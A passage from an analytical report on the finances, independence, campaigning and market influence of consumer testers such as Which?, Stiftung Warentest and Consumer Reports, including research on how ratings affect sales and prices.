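| Readers | about £60.5m | 72% | €50.2m | 78% |
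| Licences, referral fees and partnerships | about £21m | 25% | €5.7m | 9% |
| Investments | £1.2m | 1% | €6.9m | 11% |
| State | none | 0% | €0.5m | 1% |
| Other | £0.9m | 1% | €1.1m | 2% |
| Total | £83.7m | | €64.5m | |

Both organisations get roughly three quarters of their income from readers. For the rest, Which? relies on business partners, whose payments rose from £18 million to £21 million in a year, while Stiftung Warentest relies on an endowment, a fund whose investment returns it can spend.

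Consumer Reports also has memberships and retail commissions, and it asks its supporters for donations. Which? receives hardly any donations. The Charity Commission lists none from 2021 to 2024 and £30,000 in 2025, which was a grant for a specific purpose. The trustees of Which? have since considered the results of talks with philanthropic foundations about new income. Foundation grants don't require a tester to win subscribers, but they can steer it towards subjects that interest the donor.

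### How long subscriptions can last

Which? lost 4.1% of its members in each of the last two years, and it describes their number as stabilised. The decline has stopped getting faster, but it has not stopped. If a fraction *r* of members leaves each year, the number falls to half after *t* years, where

(1 − *r*)ᵗ = ½, so *t* = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.041, *t* is 0.693 / 0.0419, or about 17 years. The table applies the same formula to Stiftung Warentest's figures.

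| Group | Decline in latest year | Years until half remain |
|---|---|---|
| All Stiftung Warentest subscribers | 2.4% | 29 |
| Which? members | 4.1% | 17 |
| Print subscribers to *test* | 6.1% | 11 |

These are projections from a year or two of data. Still, *test* did better than German consumer magazines overall, whose subscriptions fell by 9.9% in 2023.

Which?'s subscription income fell because it lost members. It earned about £118 in subscriptions per member in the latest year, almost the same as the year before, so it did not make up for the losses by charging more. Its total trading income fell from £88.1 million in 2021 to £81.5 million in 2025. Prices in Britain rose by more than a fifth over that period, so the fall was about a quarter after inflation.

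Stiftung Warentest raised its income from *test* by 1.2%, although it sold fewer copies. It is also moving readers to its website, where the number of customers paying for full access rose by 16% to 109,395. Each of them brings in about €49 a year. A print reader of *test* brings in about €74, but printing and distribution take up to €21 of that, so the foundation loses little when a reader switches to the website instead of leaving altogether.

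Which? can probably replace the lost subscriptions for some years. A 4.1% fall costs it about £2.5 million a year at first, and its other commercial income has just grown by £3 million. But if it keeps its trading income at £81.5 million in this way while members continue to leave at the same rate, it would stay solvent but get less than half of that income from readers in about nine years.

### How referral fees work

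Like Consumer Reports, Which? earns commission through affiliate links to shops. The shop or an intermediary tracks each reader's visit and reports any sale, and Which? records the income monthly. Price comparison sites also pay Which? a referral fee when a reader changes supplier, and it earns another when a reader takes out life insurance. Which? reported strong growth in all three of its main lines, which it calls switching, retail affiliates and money partnerships.

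Each fee is small, so a tester needs many sales. At a commission of 5%, Which? would earn £20 from the sale of a £400 washing machine. It would need 125,000 such sales, or one for every four members, to replace £2.5 million in lost subscriptions. An £800 machine would earn it £40, so a commission based on price rewards a tester for sending readers to expensive products, even if it gains nothing from favouring one brand over another.

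Which? also earns money from services it builds with other companies. Its home energy planning service, run with a company called Snugg, has advised more than 10,000 homeowners. Which? would have spent much more developing it alone. But readers may take advice on heat pumps or insulation as seriously as a test result, so the partner has to meet the same standard of independence.

### What an endowment pays for

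Stiftung Warentest would have lost €3.1 million in 2023 without its investments, which earned €6.9 million and left it with a surplus of €3.7 million. The investment income was a return of about 3.8% on the foundation's core capital of €180 million. In 2022 it also lost about €3.2 million before investment income.

The foundation added €5.3 million to a reserve that preserves the value of its capital, using the whole surplus and another €1.6 million from other reserves. An endowment that stays at €180 million while prices rise pays for fewer tests every year, so part of the return has to go back into the fund.

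The federal government no longer helps to close the gap. It paid the foundation between €2.1 million and €5.5 million a year from 2014 to 2020, and stopped after a payment of €490,000 in 2023 because the endowment had reached its planned size. The foundation has called the money a compensation payment, which makes sense because its statutes forbid it to sell advertising.

Without the last grant, the 2023 loss before investments would have been €3.6 million. Adding 2% to the capital to offset modest inflation would take another €3.6 million. The total, €7.2 million, is slightly more than the investments earned. The endowment therefore roughly covers the present shortfall but leaves little for a bad year on the markets, let alone for a claim as large as Pyrexx's €7.7 million.

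The foundation also saved on testing. Its direct spending on investigations fell by 8% to €7.3 million in 2023, even though it ran nine more product tests than in 2022. Sharing tests with other countries may explain some of the saving. But staff costs rose by €2.4 million, nearly twice the increase in sales. If they keep rising faster than sales, there will be pressure to cut tests, which are the reason people subscribe.

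Which? has no comparable endowment. It held £52 million in cash and investments in June 2025, enough for about seven months' spending. At the German foundation's rate of return, it would need about £555 million invested to cover its £21.1 million of research and campaigning. Most of the £16.9 million investment gain it reported that year was growth from earlier years, which it turned into cash when it changed investment managers.

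Which? is deliberately spending some of these reserves. It spent £4.3 million more than its income in 2023/24 and £0.7 million more in 2024/25, because it kept up its charitable work while investing in its trading company. The profit the company donated to the charity fell from £9 million to £3.5 million, and Which? expects it to fall again before the new services pay off. This is a reasonable use of reserves if the services do pay off, but otherwise Which? will have fewer members and smaller reserves.

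### Which income threatens independence

A source of income is most dangerous if the payer benefits from a particular verdict and the tester cannot afford to lose the payer. Subscriptions are the safest source by this standard, because no single member paying £118 a year can influence Which? by threatening to leave. Readers as a group can still influence a tester, because a dramatic bad result may sell more copies than a dull good one. Suzuki accused Consumers Union of being influenced in this way.

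State money threatens a tester's independence in a different way. The German government rarely cares which hairdryer wins, but it is a single payer, and it appoints Stiftung Warentest's supervisory board. From 2014 to 2020, its yearly payment was at most about a tenth of the foundation's income. Ending the payment removed one of the government's two means of influence, but the government still appoints the board.

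Licence fees may tempt a tester to grade leniently, but no single company pays enough to have much influence. A manufacturer with 20 average licences would provide about 0.3% of Stiftung Warentest's income. The sums are not growing either. According to Stiftung Warentest's *Jahresbericht 2022*, a licence cost between €10,300 and €59,300 that year. The foundation raised its prices by about 10% for 2023, and the number of new contracts fell by 13%, so it cannot easily make up for lost readers by charging more for its logo.

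Selling licences makes it easy for critics to accuse testers of lenient grading. In *Stiftung Warentest* (2026), a press release from the insurance broker Versicherungsmakler Experten GmbH, Maximilian Waizmann complained that 117 of 278 dental insurance policies had been rated "very good" and suggested that hardly any insurer would pay between €11,990 and €49,990 to advertise a "satisfactory". The broker has its own interest in how people choose dental insurance, and the number of top grades does not prove bias. Insurers can read the published criteria and rewrite their policies to meet them, which would raise the grades without any leniency. Waizmann's complaint that the test rated only cover for dental prostheses, not treatment or prevention, is a better argument because readers can check it.

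Referral fees are a greater threat than licences because they reward the tester for each sale, which creates an incentive in every recommendation, whereas a licence brings in a fixed fee. Much of the money could also come from a few large retailers or comparison sites. If one partner paid a quarter of Which?'s £21 million and then left, Which? would lose more than seven times its latest deficit.

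The type of product also matters. Shops usually sell competing brands, but with insurance or broadband, the money may come from the company whose product Which? is comparing, and that is close to advertising.

There is some evidence that Which? has resisted the pressure. In the same year it earned commission on life insurance, it ran a campaign that named insurers charging high interest on monthly payments and gathered more than 170,000 supporters. But the campaign did not target life insurance, so it is weaker evidence than a bad rating for a company that pays Which? commission. Which? has published principles for its commercial partnerships and says it will criticise companies whatever they pay. It could add two rules that outsiders can check: a limit on the share of its income from any one partner, and links to the cheapest seller whether or not that seller pays.

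Investments are the income source least likely to influence a verdict, as long as the tester does not hold large stakes in companies it tests. But a market fall can cut a tester's income even when it has done nothing wrong.

### Testers that ran short of money

Consumers' Research shows what happens when readers have an alternative. After its strikers founded a rival, it dwindled and eventually stopped testing.

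ÖKO-TEST, the German magazine whose label was litigated in the Federal Court of Justice, came close to using up its capital. At the end of 2022 it had accumulated losses of €5.3 million, more than its share capital of €5.1 million, according to ÖKO-TEST's *Oeko Test AG Jahresabschluss Offenlegung 2023* (2024). A further reserve kept its net worth positive, at €478,000. A profit of about €582,000 in 2023 more than doubled that, but a claim the size of Pyrexx's would still have been seven times its net worth.

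ÖKO-TEST's *Jahresabschluss Offenlegung 2024* (2025) shows that its results go into the group accounts of Deutsche Druck- und Verlagsgesellschaft, the media holding company of Germany's Social Democratic Party. An owner like this can help a small tester survive losses, but readers then have to trust the owner as well as the tester. ÖKO-TEST's board declared that dealings within the group had not put the company at a disadvantage, but that declaration covers the terms of its business, not whether the owner influences the tests.

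Stiftung Warentest also depended on outside money for decades, but in that time it built a fund that no owner or donor can take away. That is the better model for a tester that can find a founder willing to pay. Few can, because a sum like €180 million would cover Which?'s entire consumer research for about 13 years.

### AI answers and the next free riders

A shopper who asks an AI chatbot for the best dishwasher may get an answer that draws on a tester's results without visiting the tester's website. News reports already revealed the winner, but they usually appeared once and named the source. A chatbot can also answer follow-up questions about price, size or noise, and readers used to pay for those answers.

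Which? lists AI among its main financial risks. It says that the way people find reviews changed significantly during 2024/25 and that changes in search and AI are affecting traffic to its website. Stiftung Warentest's website traffic held steady in 2023 at about 72 million visits, and the share that came from search engines rose from 67.3% to 69.5%. That dependence on search makes it vulnerable if search engines start to answer questions themselves.

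If AI answers took away 30% of those search visits, the website would lose about 21% of its traffic. If sales of single articles fell in proportion, the foundation would lose €0.7 million a year, about 1% of its income. The loss from fewer new subscribers would build more slowly but become larger. The website brought in about 28% of new subscribers to *Finanztest*, the foundation's financial magazine, and 18% of those to *test*. If it also brought in all 28,241 new annual website subscriptions, 21% less traffic would mean about 8,700 fewer new subscribers a year. At €50 each, that would cost €0.4 million in the first year, eventually growing to about €2.6 million a year if one in six subscribers leaves each year. Together the two losses would then more than double the foundation's 2023 shortfall before investment income.

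Which? is exposed in a second way, because the commissions replacing its subscription income also depend on visits. A reader who gets the answer from a chatbot does not click on the link that earns the commission. Endorsement fees are safer, since a Best Buy logo works in a shop without a website visit. Newsletters also help because they reach readers without a search engine, and Which? now has 3.2 million sign-ups for its free ones. It has also introduced a 30-day pass for people who need advice only briefly, and it is using AI in its own research.

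Testers could also sell their results to AI companies. This would bring in money from businesses that now use the work for free, but it would replace many small payers with a few large ones, including some whose products the testers review. Stiftung Warentest has already compared how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and DeepSeek respond to medical symptoms, according to Kurier's *ChatGPT als Arzt?*. A tester that earned a tenth of its income from one of these companies would find it harder to convince readers that its rating of that company's product was fair.

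Consumer Reports has been developing AI products. Heltzel (2026), in *Consumer Reports sues former senior employees*, reports the organisation's claim that two people who worked on those products set up a competing business at the same time. This is only an allegation so far, but if it is true, the staff who know how to turn test results into an AI adviser may be as valuable to a tester as its laboratories, and much easier to lose. A competitor would still need reliable measurements to give good advice, and someone would have to pay for the products tested.

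## Testing and campaigning in one organisation

Readers of Consumer Reports and Which? pay for lobbying and legal action as well as tests. Stiftung Warentest's magazine readers don't pay for campaigning, because the foundation's statutes keep it out of politics and a separate organisation does that work. The difference matters because a manufacturer may doubt that an organisation can test its product fairly while demanding a recall or suing the company.

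### Who does the campaigning

Consumer Reports uses its test results to press lawmakers, regulators and companies for change. It has no special legal powers, so it relies on petitions, publicity and staff who sit on the committees that write industry standards.

Which? has legal powers, and its annual report lists using them to uphold consumer law among its purposes. One of these powers is the super-complaint, a formal complaint that a feature of a market is harming consumers. Only government-approved organisations can file one, and the regulator must publish an answer within 90 days.

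The regulator doesn't have to do what the complainant wants, though. In September 2016 Which? filed a super-complaint about scams that trick people into transferring money to a fraudster. The Payment Systems Regulator agreed there was a problem but did not make the banks pay. Some banks signed a voluntary refund code in 2019, and refunds became compulsory for most victims only in October 2024.

In Germany, the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), the federation of consumer advice centres and other consumer associations, lobbies the government and sues companies. Its best-known lawsuit was against Volkswagen over the diesel software. It filed the case in November 2018, on the day a new law first allowed consumer associations to sue on behalf of large groups of consumers. In February 2020 Volkswagen agreed to pay up to €830 million to about 260,000 owners. Stiftung Warentest took no part,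 so it did not have to grade a company it was suing.

A drawback of the German arrangement is that Stiftung Warentest's staff know the most about a dangerous product they have tested, but have to leave the lobbying to people who did not test it. The foundation can still warn the public, as it did about the child car seats in 2017.

### Dressers that tip over

A dresser can fall on a small child who pulls out a drawer and climbs on it. The American furniture industry's voluntary standard required a dresser to stay upright with 50 pounds hanging from an open drawer. Consumer Reports tested 24 dressers with up to 60 pounds, because some of the children at risk weigh more than 50, and published the results in 2018. Some models fell over but others held the heavier weight, which showed that manufacturers could meet a stricter standard.

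Consumer Reports then lobbied for a binding rule. In December 2022 Congress passed the STURDY Act, which called for tests that simulate a child of up to 60 pounds and account for carpets and loaded drawers. In April 2023 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator, made a strengthened industry standard mandatory for dressers manufactured on or after 1 September 2023.

Consumer Reports deserves only part of the credit for the law. Parents whose children had died also campaigned for it, and IKEA had recalled 29 million chests and dressers in the United States in 2016, before the tests. The tests helped by showing what the existing standard missed, which is hard to prove from accident reports alone.

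The campaign also affected the test, because Consumer Reports tested dressers with the weight it wanted the law to require. Using the same weight for every model was fair to manufacturers, but a dresser that met the industry's own standard could still get a bad result.

### The claim against Apple

Which?'s largest legal action, begun in November 2024, did not come from product tests. Which? alleges that Apple stops iPhone and iPad owners from storing certain types of file with any other cloud service, so only Apple's iCloud can back up a whole device. It also alleges that Apple's menus and prompts steer users towards iCloud, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (CPO Application)* (2026). Which? says users get 5 gigabytes free and then pay between 99p and £54.99, depending on how much more storage they need, and argues that competition would have lowered these prices.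 Apple says the claims are unfounded and that nobody has to use iCloud, according to The Straits Times' *British tribunal gives go-ahead for $5 billion lawsuit against Apple over iCloud services* (2026).

The claim covered people in the UK who had used iCloud since November 2018, unless they opted out. Which? estimated their number at about 38.5 million, or 77 for every Which? member. Few would sue alone over such a small loss.

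In June 2026 Which? still put the claim at about £3 billion, or up to £77 per person, but the figures in the judgment are lower. They are £1.19 billion to £1.67 billion for people who paid for storage, plus £162 million for people who did not. With interest, the total is £1.66 billion to £2.25 billion, or £43 to £58 per person. Interest up to a trial in 2028 and a longer claim period could explain some of the gap.

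The most unusual part of Which?'s case was its claim for people who had paid nothing. If Apple charged £8 for storage that would have cost £5 in a competitive market, a buyer lost £3. Someone willing to pay up to £6 bought nothing and lost the £1 of benefit they would have had at the lower price. Two of the tribunal's three members thought that Which? could claim for this second kind of loss. The chair, Mr Justice Waksman, disagreed, reasoning that such a person had only lost the chance to pay £5 for something worth £5 on the market. Apple got permission to appeal.

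The money then ran out. A litigation funder, LCM, had agreed to provide just over £30 million, and insurers covered up to £15 million of Apple's costs. Taking on that £45 million itself would have used up most of Which?'s cash and investments. Apple had warned the Competition Appeal Tribunal about LCM, whose parent company had reported doubts about whether it could stay in business. The tribunal found that Which? had checked the funding carefully, but its *Order (Consequential Matters)* (2026) required a monthly letter about any important change in the funder's finances. The order also listed a nine-week trial for October 2028.

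By October 2026 Which? had no funding to defend the appeal, so it dropped the claim for people who had paid nothing. The law firm Macfarlanes (2026) reports in *Which? Withdraws Part Of ICloud Claim Against Apple* that Which? also ended its funding agreement with LCM, saying that LCM had breached it and could not remedy the breach. The tribunal paused the whole case until 16 November while Which? looked for new funding and insurance.

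Future claims may be harder to start. The government thinks the threshold for approving such cases is too low and has proposed changing it, according to HSF Kramer's *Litigation Developments*, a law firm's bulletin. The government has also proposed changes to how claimants fund these cases.

### Whether a campaigner can test fairly

Which? also reviews Apple's laptops, and Apple could reasonably ask whether a tester that accuses it of breaking the law will score its next laptop fairly. Apple's lawyers did not challenge Which?'s own fitness to represent consumers, but that is little evidence that the tests are fair. The tribunal had to decide whether Which? would act in the interests of iCloud users, and a grudge against Apple would not have disqualified it.

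Which? calculates its laptop scores only from laboratory measurements and ratings, so a campaigner would find it hard to lower one product's score. The greater risk is that a campaign influences what Which? measures. The Which? *Impact report* for 2024/25 describes a test of 12 smart products, including air fryers and televisions. Which? worked with data protection specialists on a framework for good privacy, then scored the products against it. None scored much above 50%, and Which? used the results to press for stricter rules.

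Which? had based the framework on the standard it wanted companies to reach, so low scores were likely, and a score "below 50%" reflects the framework as much as the products. There were still grounds for the criticism. Some air fryers requested permission to listen to conversations, which few buyers would expect, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, agreed that many of the products fell short.

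Consumer Reports' car ratings have a similar overlap. The organisation has campaigned for automatic emergency braking on every car, and it adds points to a car's score if the system is standard on every version. Both the campaign and the extra points help buyers who want a safe car. But a carmaker that sells the system as an option misses those points partly because it disagrees with Consumer Reports about what should be standard.

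The usual defence of combining testing with campaigning is that testing makes the campaigning more accurate. Which? found that online marketplaces were listing toys with strangulation risks and magnets that a child could swallow, and it persuaded the marketplaces to remove them. AliExpress thanked Which? for sending its test results. In all, marketplaces removed more than 30 unsafe listings that year, though the same or similar products often returned. Marketplaces could more easily have dismissed complaints from a group without a laboratory.

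Campaigning on test results only works if the tests are right. In 2007 Consumer Reports published a report calling for the recall of two infant car seats, and had to withdraw it two weeks later. It admitted the mistake despite having publicly demanded a recall, which is some evidence that campaigners can back down.

The Suzuki Samurai is better evidence for the objection. When Consumers Union published its bad rating in 1988, it also asked the government to recall the vehicle. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration refused to open an investigation, but Consumers Union repeated its criticism eight years later. It may have been right, since regulators can also make mistakes. But an organisation that has publicly demanded a recall will be more embarrassed if a retest shows that the product is acceptable.

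Defenders also argue that testing and campaigning both serve the reader, but this is only partly true. Members pay for the product reviews, while campaigns are meant to help everyone, including the roughly 38 million people in the Apple claim who are not members. The two groups usually want the same thing, but the work for both comes out of the same budget.

Manufacturers that sued testers have mainly complained about bad methods, false statements or a desire to sell magazines, rather than lobbying. Stiftung Warentest keeps testing separate from campaigning and has still been sued.

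Which? does not keep its testers and campaigners far apart. It says its policy researchers and investigative journalists work closely with its legal and policy experts. If Which? scored Apple's products lower after November 2024 than other ICRT members did in the same joint tests, Apple would have good grounds for complaint. Which? could reduce the risk of campaigns influencing its tests by settling each test programme before it chooses a campaign target, and by letting industry comment on the draft programme, as Stiftung Warentest does.

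### Accusations of communism

Consumers Union's early opponents attacked its politics more than its measurements. Its politics were easy to attack because the organisation grew out of a strike and reported on working conditions.

J. B. Matthews, who had been on the management side during the strike at Consumers' Research, later became an investigator for Martin Dies's congressional committee on "un-American activities". In December 1939 Dies released a report by Matthews that described Consumers Union and other consumer groups as communist fronts. Matthews was not a neutral witness, since his own side had made the same accusation against the strikers four years earlier.

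The Hearst newspapers, which had campaigned against Schlink and Kallet, also had a commercial interest. Hearst published *Good Housekeeping*, which gave its seal of approval to products advertised in its pages, and a tester that refused advertising threatened that business.

Consumers Union stayed on the committee's list of suspect organisations until 1954. During those years it gave less space to working conditions and presented itself more as a scientific laboratory. It is hard to tell how much of this was a response to the attacks, because most subscribers probably cared more about the products. A ban on political representation like Stiftung Warentest's would have made such accusations harder to sustain, but it would also have prevented Consumers Union from lobbying for safety laws.

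### How Which? estimates its impact

Which? estimates that its work was worth as much as £550 million to consumers in the year to June 2025, up from about £400 million the year before. The estimate covers money, time and stress, and includes the effects of campaigns that recently led to new rules. Which? bases it on official data, its own surveys, casework records and website statistics.

The impact report gives a value in pounds for only some of the benefits:

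| Benefit | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Lower losses from drip pricing and fake reviews | £130m |
| More refunds for victims of bank transfer scams | £100m |
| Lower losses from fraudulent online content | £30m |
| Lower interest for people who pay for insurance monthly | £25m |
| Claims made with Which?'s complaints tools | £19m |
| Total | £304m |

That leaves £246 million, or 45% of the estimate. Most of it may come from the six million purchases and household decisions that Which? says its advice made easier. If all of it did, each decision would be worth £41 on average. That is plausible for avoiding a bad washing machine but high for choosing kitchen roll.

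The largest item in the table is also doubtful. Drip pricing means adding compulsory fees to a price as the customer goes through the purchase. Which? says it cost consumers more than £500 million a year. The ban took effect in April 2025, so less than three months of it fell in the reporting year. At £500 million a year, drip pricing would have cost consumers about £118 million in that time. Even a ban that worked perfectly would not have saved £130 million unless savings on fake reviews made up the difference or drip pricing cost well over £500 million a year. Which? may also have counted savings it expects later, since it says the estimate includes people who "stand to benefit in the near future".

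It is also hard to say how much Which? contributed to a new law's benefit. The campaigns in the table account for £285 million. If Parliament and regulators would have delivered three quarters of that benefit without Which?, its share would be about £71 million. Banks may also recover some of the £100 million in refunds from their customers, which would reduce the gain to consumers.

Even so, the benefit of the work probably exceeded its cost. Which? spent £21.1 million on research and campaigning that year, so the estimate would have to be 26 times too high before the benefit fell below that amount.

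The estimate matters more as a target. Which? aims to deliver twice as much benefit in the six years to 2030 as in the previous six, and it judges its performance partly by this measure. A change in the law can add £100 million to the total, while an accurate test of slushy machines adds almost nothing, so the target favours campaigns over tests. Which? would insist on seeing the calculation behind a manufacturer's estimate of its product's benefits. It could apply the same standard to itself by publishing the share of each change it credits to its work and asking outside economists to check the figures.

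## What ratings do to sales, prices and quality

Which? can count the purchases that its advice made easier, but it is harder to show that a rating changed what people bought. A vacuum cleaner that cleans well will get a good grade and will also sell well because owners recommend it to friends, so good grades and high sales would go together even if nobody read the tests.

An accurate tester's influence on sales is hard to measure. Suppose a product's sales are *S* = *a* + *bR* + *cQ*, where *R* is its rating, *Q* is its quality and *b* is the influence of the rating. If the tester is always right, *R* equals *Q*, and sales rise by *b* + *c* for each extra point of quality. Researchers can then estimate only that sum from sales figures, not *b* itself. To measure *b*, they need a rating that changes while the product stays the same.

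### A false rating of infant car seats

Consumer Reports accidentally created such a case in January 2007, when it published infant car-seat ratings and soon retracted them. The seats had not changed, and the ratings were a poor guide to their safety. The government's road safety agency bought 11 of the 12 models, repeated the test and got "very different results", according to KPBS.

Simonsohn (2011), in *Lessons from an "Oops" at Consumer Reports*, studied buyers' response in 5,471 online auctions held in the three months before and the three months after the article. The auctions covered six models that the magazine had rated in both 2005 and 2007. The false results moved four of the models down the ranking and two up. Each place gained or lost changed the average auction price by three percentage points, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a magazine of his university. The average move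 was four places, or 12%, so a $100 seat that fell that far would have sold for about $88.

Prices returned almost immediately to their earlier level after the retraction, except for an Evenflo seat that had also failed at the standard 30 mph, whose price stayed down. Buyers seem to have followed the correction in some detail. Prices show no sign that many parents took surviving a 70 mph crash as proof that a seat was sturdy, though a cautious parent could have reasoned that way.

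This is the cleanest evidence that a consumer tester's ratings influence buyers, although the false ratings stood for only two weeks. If the auctions were spread evenly over the six months, about 420 took place in those two weeks, or 70 per model. Auction prices also do not show how many new seats shops sold.

Simonsohn concedes that the case was unusual. Parents care more about safety than about price, and he considers Consumer Reports the most influential source of its kind in the United States. The correction was also widely publicised. Consumer Reports sent postcards to its print subscribers, and local newspapers ran 118 stories about the retraction, compared with 51 about the original test. Pyrexx, whose false grade stood for more than three years, could not expect its customers to return so quickly.

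### Wine scores on the shelf and in the newspaper

Researchers can also create the change in a rating themselves. *Expert Opinion and the Demand for Experience Goods* (Hilger, Rafert and Villas-Boas, 2011) reports an experiment in a Californian supermarket that sold 1,089 wines. The researchers randomly chose 150 of the 476 wines that critics had scored. For four weeks in April 2006, they displayed the scores beside the prices of the 93 chosen wines that were on the shelf. The chain had set its prices before it knew which wines would have their scores displayed.

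They then compared sales with those of the same wines in 38 similar stores without labels. Sales of the labelled wines rose by about 25% relative to the other stores, between a third and a half of the effect of a price discount. The table shows the average number of bottles sold per wine.

| Critics' score | Wines labelled | Labelled store, March | Labelled store, April | Other stores, March | Other stores, April | Change relative to other stores |
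|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 81 | 13 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 13.8 | 12.7 | −0.7 |
| 81 or above | 80 | 9.4 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 9.6 | +3.2 |

The difference between the rows suggests that shoppers read the scores, since a label that merely drew attention to a wine would have helped bad wines as much as good ones. The first row covers only 13 wines, but the label's effect also rose with the score across all 93.

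The experiment used labels in only one store, so anything else that happened there in April could have affected the result. The effect was about 40% when compared with the single most similar store, but it was smaller when compared with a group of nine stores and could have been due to chance. The store's customers were also much richer than average.

*Do Expert Reviews Affect the Demand for Wine?* (Friberg and Grönqvist, 2012) found a smaller but longer-lasting effect in Sweden. It compared five years of weekly sales at the state-owned monopoly retailer with the dates of 5,093 press reviews of 526 wines. Demand rose by 6% in the week after a good review, and the effect remained detectable for more than 20 weeks. Sweden banned wine advertising for the first 16 months of the period, and the estimates were similar before and after the ban ended, so advertising that coincided with the reviews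 is unlikely to explain the effect.

In Sweden, being reviewed at all raised a wine's sales by about 2% in the following week, and a bad verdict lowered them by about 2%, so a wine with a bad review sold about as well as one with none. The Californian shoppers avoided low-scoring wines, perhaps because better-scored bottles stood on the same shelf.

A label beside the price reaches every shopper who looks at the bottle, whereas a newspaper review reaches only readers who remember it. If 24% of Swedish wine buyers had seen a review and responded as strongly as the Californians, average sales would have risen by 6%. Such gains help to explain why companies pay for test marks. A company that makes €5 on each unit must sell 2,260 more units to cover Stiftung Warentest's lowest licence fee of €11,300. If the mark raised sales by 25%, the company would recover the fee if it normally sold about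 9,000 units a year. If the mark raised sales by only 6%, it would need to normally sell about 38,000.

Those figures are for wine, though, which is a poor guide to products such as dishwashers. Buyers can disagree with a critic's opinion of a wine more easily than with a laboratory's test results. Dewenter and Heimeshoff (2015), in *Do expert reviews really drive demand?*, point out that most research on reviews concerns goods such as wine, books and films, whose quality is partly a matter of taste.

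Scores can change sales a lot while benefiting shoppers only a little. *Random Utility Models, Wine, and Experts* (Villas-Boas, Bonnet and Hilger, 2021), a follow-up to the Californian experiment, estimated that removing the scores would leave shoppers worse off by about 1% of the store's wine revenue, or about $6,000 on the $605,000 of wine it sold in 24 weeks. People who switched to a better-scored bottle would usually have bought something nearly as good anyway. The estimated loss was greater for shoppers on lower incomes.

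### Poor grades from Stiftung Warentest

German data come closer to the work of a consumer tester. Olbrich, Jansen and Teller (2016), in *Quantifying Anti-Consumption of Private Labels and National Brands*, used almost 5.5 million purchase records from about 30,000 households for 2006 to 2011. They identified 30 products, including coffee, chocolate, shampoo, detergent and pet food, that Stiftung Warentest had graded "sufficient" or worse, and compared the 34 weeks before and after each grade appeared.

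Market shares fell considerably, and national brands lost more than supermarkets' own brands. Olbrich and colleagues had expected this difference, reasoning that people remember a bad grade more easily if they know the brand from its advertising.

The finding is more relevant to testers than the wine studies are, because the products were on ordinary shelves and the grades were real, but the design is weaker. Using market share accounts for seasonal changes in demand for coffee overall, but a coffee's share would also fall if it was already losing customers before the test. A company that switches to cheaper ingredients, for example, could lose customers and get a bad grade as a result.

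Retailers also reacted to the grades. They put the poorly graded national brands on special offer less often, probably to protect their own reputation. Some of the lost market share may therefore have come from fewer offers rather than from shoppers reading the test.

Older German surveys also suggest that retailers matter. In one from 1984, which Olbrich and colleagues summarise, 82% of retailers said that sales of a product fell after a poor grade, and revenue dropped by 15% to 27%. Up to 92% of the shops and mail-order companies stopped selling such products. Yet only 19% of manufacturers reported a significant fall in revenue. Manufacturers may have been reluctant to admit losses, or one bad product may have mattered little to a company that made many. These figures are recollections from interviews and, like the losses that Pyrexx claimed in court, are weaker evidence than purchase records.

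### Price and tested quality

Shoppers who have no test to consult often treat price as a sign of quality. Bart de Langhe, a marketing professor at the University of Colorado, came across a striking counter-example when he looked up two child car seats. The one that cost $300 scored significantly lower with Consumer Reports for crash protection and ease of use than one that cost $50, according to TED's *Use online reviews to decide what to buy?*

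One pair of seats proves little, but larger samples also show a weak link between price and quality. Friberg and Grönqvist report the correlation between a wine's price and its average grade in each of six Swedish publications. The correlations ranged from 0 to 0.40, where 0 means that price and grade were unrelated and 1 means that they rose together perfectly. Even at 0.40, price accounted for only 16% of the variation in grades (0.40²). But some reviewers may have been judging value for money, which would lower the correlation.

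Ratings could in principle strengthen the link, because a manufacturer could charge more for a test winner and would have to discount a failure. Car-seat prices behaved this way, but those were auctions, where bidders set the price. In shops the evidence is mixed:

- In Sweden, prices were no more likely to rise in the 25 weeks after a good review than after any other review. The median wine changed price only twice in the whole period, so there was little movement to detect.
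- In California, shoppers paid less attention to price when they could see a score. This would let a shop charge more for well-scored wines, but the finding is only weakly significant.
- In Germany, the average price that households paid for national brands rose after a bad grade, because retailers offered fewer discounts. If a packet of coffee costs €5 normally and €4 on offer, and half of all packets sell on offer, the average price is €4.50. If only a fifth sell on offer, it is €4.80.

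In an earlier German survey, from 1984, 40% of the department stores interviewed said they had done the opposite and lowered the price of products with poor grades. A department store with unsold hairdryers has good reason to cut their price, whereas a supermarket can leave a shampoo out of next week's leaflet. There is therefore no reliable evidence that ratings generally raise the price of winners in shops.

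### Online stars and laboratory scores

Most shoppers now see customers' star ratings before they see any test. In *Navigating by the stars* (2016), de Langhe, Philip Fernbach and Donald Lichtenstein compared Amazon's average user ratings with Consumer Reports scores for 1,272 products in 120 categories. They chose categories with a fairly clear standard of quality, such as bike helmets, air filters and smoke alarms.

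When two products had different average star ratings, the one with more stars also had the better test score only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, according to CU Boulder (2016). This gives a Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) of 0.57 − 0.43 = 0.14. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.22 (sin(π × 0.14 / 2)).

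Price predicted the test scores better than average star ratings did, according to *The Daily Stat from Harvard Business* (2015). The star ratings also failed to predict resale prices. The researchers had 344,157 ratings, about 270 per product, but popular products collect most of them, so many averages were based on too few ratings to mean much.

The journal printed three replies. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, argue that the low correlation is unsurprising, partly for statistical reasons. Random error would be one such reason, since it weakens any correlation. If 50% of the variation in average stars and 80% of the variation in test scores reflected real differences between products, removing the random error would raise the correlation from 0.22 to 0.22 / √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.35, which is still too weak for a shopper to rely on.

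In his reply, *Imperfect Progress*, Itamar Simonson argues that user reviews often greatly improve people's estimates of quality, and that only a small minority consult Consumer Reports. His argument supports written reviews better than star ratings, because a reviewer can mention that a kettle is noisy and let readers decide whether they care. Owners also notice things that a laboratory does not measure. Consumer Reports partly accepts this, since it counts owners' satisfaction and reported faults in its own scores. De Langhe and his colleagues answered all three replies in the same issue.

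A German study supports their main result. Köcher and Köcher (2018), in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, compared Amazon's star ratings with Stiftung Warentest's grades. The test winner was also the best-rated product on Amazon in only 69 of 224 categories (31%), according to TU Dortmund (2018). With ten products in a category, chance alone would produce a match 10% of the time, so the stars did contain some information.

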